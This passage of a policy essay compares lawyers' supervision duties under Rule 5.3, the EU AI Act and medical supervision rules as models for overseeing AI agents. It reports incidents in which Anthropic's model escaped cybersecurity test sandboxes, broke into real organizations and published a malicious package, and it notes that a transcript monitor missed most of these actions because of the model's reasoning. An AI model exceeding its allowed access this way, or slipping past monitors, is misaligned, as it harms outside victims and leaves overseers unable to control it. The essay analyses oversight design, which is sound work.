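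Under Rule 5.3(a), the failure to confirm that the connection was closed would be the hardest to defend. That check takes little effort, and the tests were designed to make a model attack whatever it could reach. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that some security specialists criticized the companies for failing to design the environments securely. The managers' best defense would be that such incidents were very rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, but reasonable care also depends on how much harm a rare event could do.

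Paragraph (a) also covers staff training. A law firm decides how to train its paralegals, but a firm that uses Claude has no say in choices like the one Anthropic made with Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, only one of them on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting around an obstacle. The company released the other version, partly because its employees found that version more usable, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

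Rule 5.3(c) depends on whether a manager or supervisor ordered or ratified the conduct, or knew of it in time to avoid or mitigate its consequences. Anthropic ordered an attack on a fictional target without limiting where the model could look, but it neither ordered nor ratified the actual break-ins. According to Anthropic, it began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package within an hour, long before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed. Paragraph (c) would therefore cover almost none of this conduct. A strict disciplinary authority might still ask why Anthropic told the affected organizations on July 27 and not on July 24, since stolen credentials can remain usable over a weekend.

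In law, an opponent also helps catch mistakes. An opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every citation in a brief within weeks, but nobody had a comparable reason to read the transcripts of these tests. Anthropic began looking for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one, and the first two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Supporters of the lawyers' model can point out that a duty on named managers might have prompted someone to check the connection, and critics that it would mostly have identified people to blame several months later. Both points seem right. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone," which is the attitude a duty to supervise is meant to produce, but it took on that responsibility voluntarily. Its new rules for outside testers also look much more like controls than supervision.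 They include closing internet access by default, verifying the configuration before every test, and using a monitor that can end a run.

### Duties on the company that builds the system

Rule 5.3 places no duty on vendors, but the European Union's AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must either build in the means of oversight or specify what the user should do. The person overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system.

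Article 26 separately requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The American guidance on lawyers' use of AI generally calls for logs but sets no retention period.

Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank 500 job applicants, and the agent marks down everyone with an employment gap. Under a rule like 5.3, the employer would have to supervise whatever agent the vendor sold it. Under Article 14, the vendor would also have to design the agent so that a trained recruiter could understand the rankings and override them. If the recruiter could see only a list of names, the vendor could not defend the design by saying the employer should have supervised more carefully.

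An employer can also take on the vendor's role. The law firm CMS (2026) gives the example of a company whose recruiter uses Microsoft's Copilot to polish the wording of résumés. The company remains an ordinary user, but if its recruiting team builds an agent that scores and shortlists candidates, the company may become a provider, with a provider's duties. This principle would be useful for American lawyers who build their own agents, because Rule 5.3 does not distinguish between building an agent and buying one. The Act would rarely apply to a law firm's agents, since its list of high-risk legal uses covers AI that assists judges, not private lawyers.

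Article 14 does not apply yet, so nobody knows how well it works. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment published on July 24. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* identifies the amendment as Regulation 2026/1744 and lists the deferred dates among its main changes. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

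### How physicians supervise

Physicians have supervised other clinicians for decades, but supervision in American medicine differs from supervision in law in two ways that matter for AI agents. Physician assistants are licensed, so a medical authority can discipline both the assistant and the physician. Medical rules also sometimes limit how many people one physician can supervise, whereas Rule 5.3 sets no such limit.

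Anesthesia has the clearest limit. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pays an anesthesiologist for directing nurse anesthetists only if the anesthesiologist directs at most four cases at once. The anesthesiologist must also examine each patient beforehand, personally take part in the most demanding stages, such as putting the patient under, check on the patient frequently, and stay close enough to handle emergencies. These are conditions for payment, not for keeping a license, but they describe supervision much more exactly than "reasonable efforts" does.

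| Regime | The supervisor's duty | The supplier's duty | Limit on one person's load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 5.3 | Reasonable efforts | None under the rule | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The user must appoint someone competent, with authority to intervene | Design the system so that people can oversee it | None |
| Medicare's anesthesia rule | Personal involvement at the dangerous stages | Not applicable; the assistant is a licensed person | Four cases at once |

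American law divides responsibility for clinical software differently. The Food and Drug Administration regulates many AI tools as medical devices, so their makers must meet safety requirements and report serious malfunctions. But a 2016 statute exempts some software that advises clinicians, as long as the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them. Congress thus accepted clinicians' ability to check the software as a substitute for regulating it, which is reasonable if they do check it.

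### Can people do the job these rules give them?

Ben Green thinks that people usually can't oversee algorithms effectively. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some required that officials keep their discretion to override it, and others demanded "meaningful" oversight. An agency can easily satisfy the first kind by having a person approve everything the machine recommends. The other two kinds assume that people can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and most of the research Green reviews finds that they do this poorly. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

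None of the policies that required meaningful oversight defined it, and the State Bar of California's guidance doesn't define "meaningful lawyer supervision and review" either. Another of Green's objections applies to Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify.

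Green also argues that a useless safeguard does harm, because it makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame to whoever operates it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the technology had not failed, and the companies behind the system also blamed the investigators. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the chief had chosen to give detectives a tool that, by his own account, was wrong 96 percent of the time.

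The evidence does not support giving up on human review altogether. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and law students in Stanford's trial on debt cases caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes. Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when the decision is made, whereas a lawyer can check immediately whether a case exists. The research is therefore stronger evidence against human oversight of judgments and forecasts than against oversight of facts the reviewer can look up.

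In place of individual oversight, Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any human review the agency relies on works. The public would then have to approve the plan. Green also sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Calculating a court deadline needs little discretion, so if tests show that software does it reliably, the software should do most of the calculation, and a reviewer might make the results worse. Deciding whether to accept a settlement needs a lot of discretion and should stay mainly with a person.

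A private company has no public to approve its plans, and a months-long approval process could not keep up with products that change every few weeks. But a company could easily adopt the demand for evidence. A hospital or bank, like a law firm, could test whether its staff catch planted errors before it counts their review as a safeguard. "Reasonable assurance" in Rule 5.3(a) could even mean such testing, although no bar authority discussed so far has required it.

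### One person and many agents

Noam Kolt, a law professor in Jerusalem, starts from a different body of law in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). The paper examines AI agents through the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and the economics of delegation. Both rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control agents, and Kolt argues that all three work badly for AI. Bonuses and fines do not motivate an AI agent, and programming one to seek money for itself would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent.

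This is less of a problem for Rule 5.3 than for agency law in general, because Rule 5.3 has never depended on deterring the assistant. A paralegal, like an AI agent, has no license to lose, so the rule holds the lawyer responsible. Agency law also makes an agent who appoints a subagent responsible for what the subagent does. An AI agent that creates five others cannot bear that responsibility, but a duty to supervise assigns it to a person who can. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that Kolt's approach and similar ones are limited as a global model because they depend on the common law and leave out other legal systems. Rule 5.3 has the same limitation.

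Kolt's point about monitoring is harder to answer. Highly capable agents may work too fast and in too many places for people to follow, and a company that pays someone to watch every step loses the benefit of using agents. Suppose an engineer supervises 20 coding agents, and each asks for approval six times an hour. The engineer has 30 seconds for each request. If a proper check takes three minutes, the engineer can supervise only three agents. If the company lets the agents act without approval on nine requests in ten, checking the remaining 12 takes 36 minutes an hour, and one engineer can supervise all 20. This works only if the company correctly identifies which requests need a person's review.

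Medicine has some evidence on how a supervisor's workload affects patients. Burns and colleagues reported in *JAMA Surgery* in 2022 that about 5.1 percent of surgical patients in 23 American hospitals died or had major complications when an anesthesiologist covered one to two overlapping operations, compared with about 5.8 percent when the anesthesiologist covered three to four. They adjusted for patients' risks, but hospitals did not assign the workloads at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The anesthesiologists were also supervising trained professionals, and they covered no more than four operations at once, which is Medicare's limit.

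Checking a sample is not enough when errors are rare and severe. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them involved break-ins. Someone who read a random 1 percent of the runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of opening at least one of the six. For a 95 percent chance, they would have had to read about 39 percent, or roughly 55,000 runs.

Software has to do most of this monitoring. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that can block an action before it happens reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the rate rose to about 50 percent. But in another of the incidents, the same monitor flagged the problem only because the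 model had written that it was causing harm. A supervisor who relies on such a monitor therefore has to know what it reads and how it can fail, which is a different skill from reviewing an assistant's work.

In adapting the anesthesia rule to AI agents, it would make more sense to limit how many consequential actions one person may approve in an hour than to limit the number of agents, and to require that person's involvement at irreversible stages. One agent with a firm's filing password can do more damage than 50 that summarize leases.

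### When the agent knows more than its supervisor

Rule 5.3 is based on the assumption that the supervisor knows more than the assistant, and a partner can usually see what is wrong with a paralegal's draft. When an agent writes better code than the engineer in charge, or reads scans better than the physician, the supervisor is the less skilled of the two. Green describes this as a mismatch, since an organization adopts an algorithm because it outperforms the staff and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

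Kolt quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that people choose an agent for specialized knowledge and so can never completely check the agent's work. Clients have always been in this position with lawyers. Few clients could spot a weak legal argument, so the law does not require them to supervise their lawyers. It relies instead on an examination before the lawyer starts work, a duty of loyalty, and the risk of discipline or a lawsuit afterward. As AI agents become more capable than their supervisors, the way states license lawyers may be a better model for governing them than the way lawyers supervise assistants.

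Kolt also wrote in early 2025 that agents more often lack competence than motivation. An examination might help with that, since a company can test whether an agent calculates deadlines correctly, but the 2026 incidents suggest that it would not be enough. The models were highly competent, and Anthropic says its testing before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. An examination would have confirmed their skill without showing how they would behave when the assigned task became impossible.

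A less expert supervisor can still control some things. An engineer who could not have written a program can run it against a set of tests, and a bank manager can compare an agent's loan forecasts with the borrowers who later default. Either can deny the agent access to a system it does not need. But neither can judge, from the agent's own account, whether an unfamiliar decision was wise. If a hospital's agent recommends an unusual treatment and the physician approves it because the agent has been right before, the record will show a licensed supervisor's decision, although the physician did little more than sign it.
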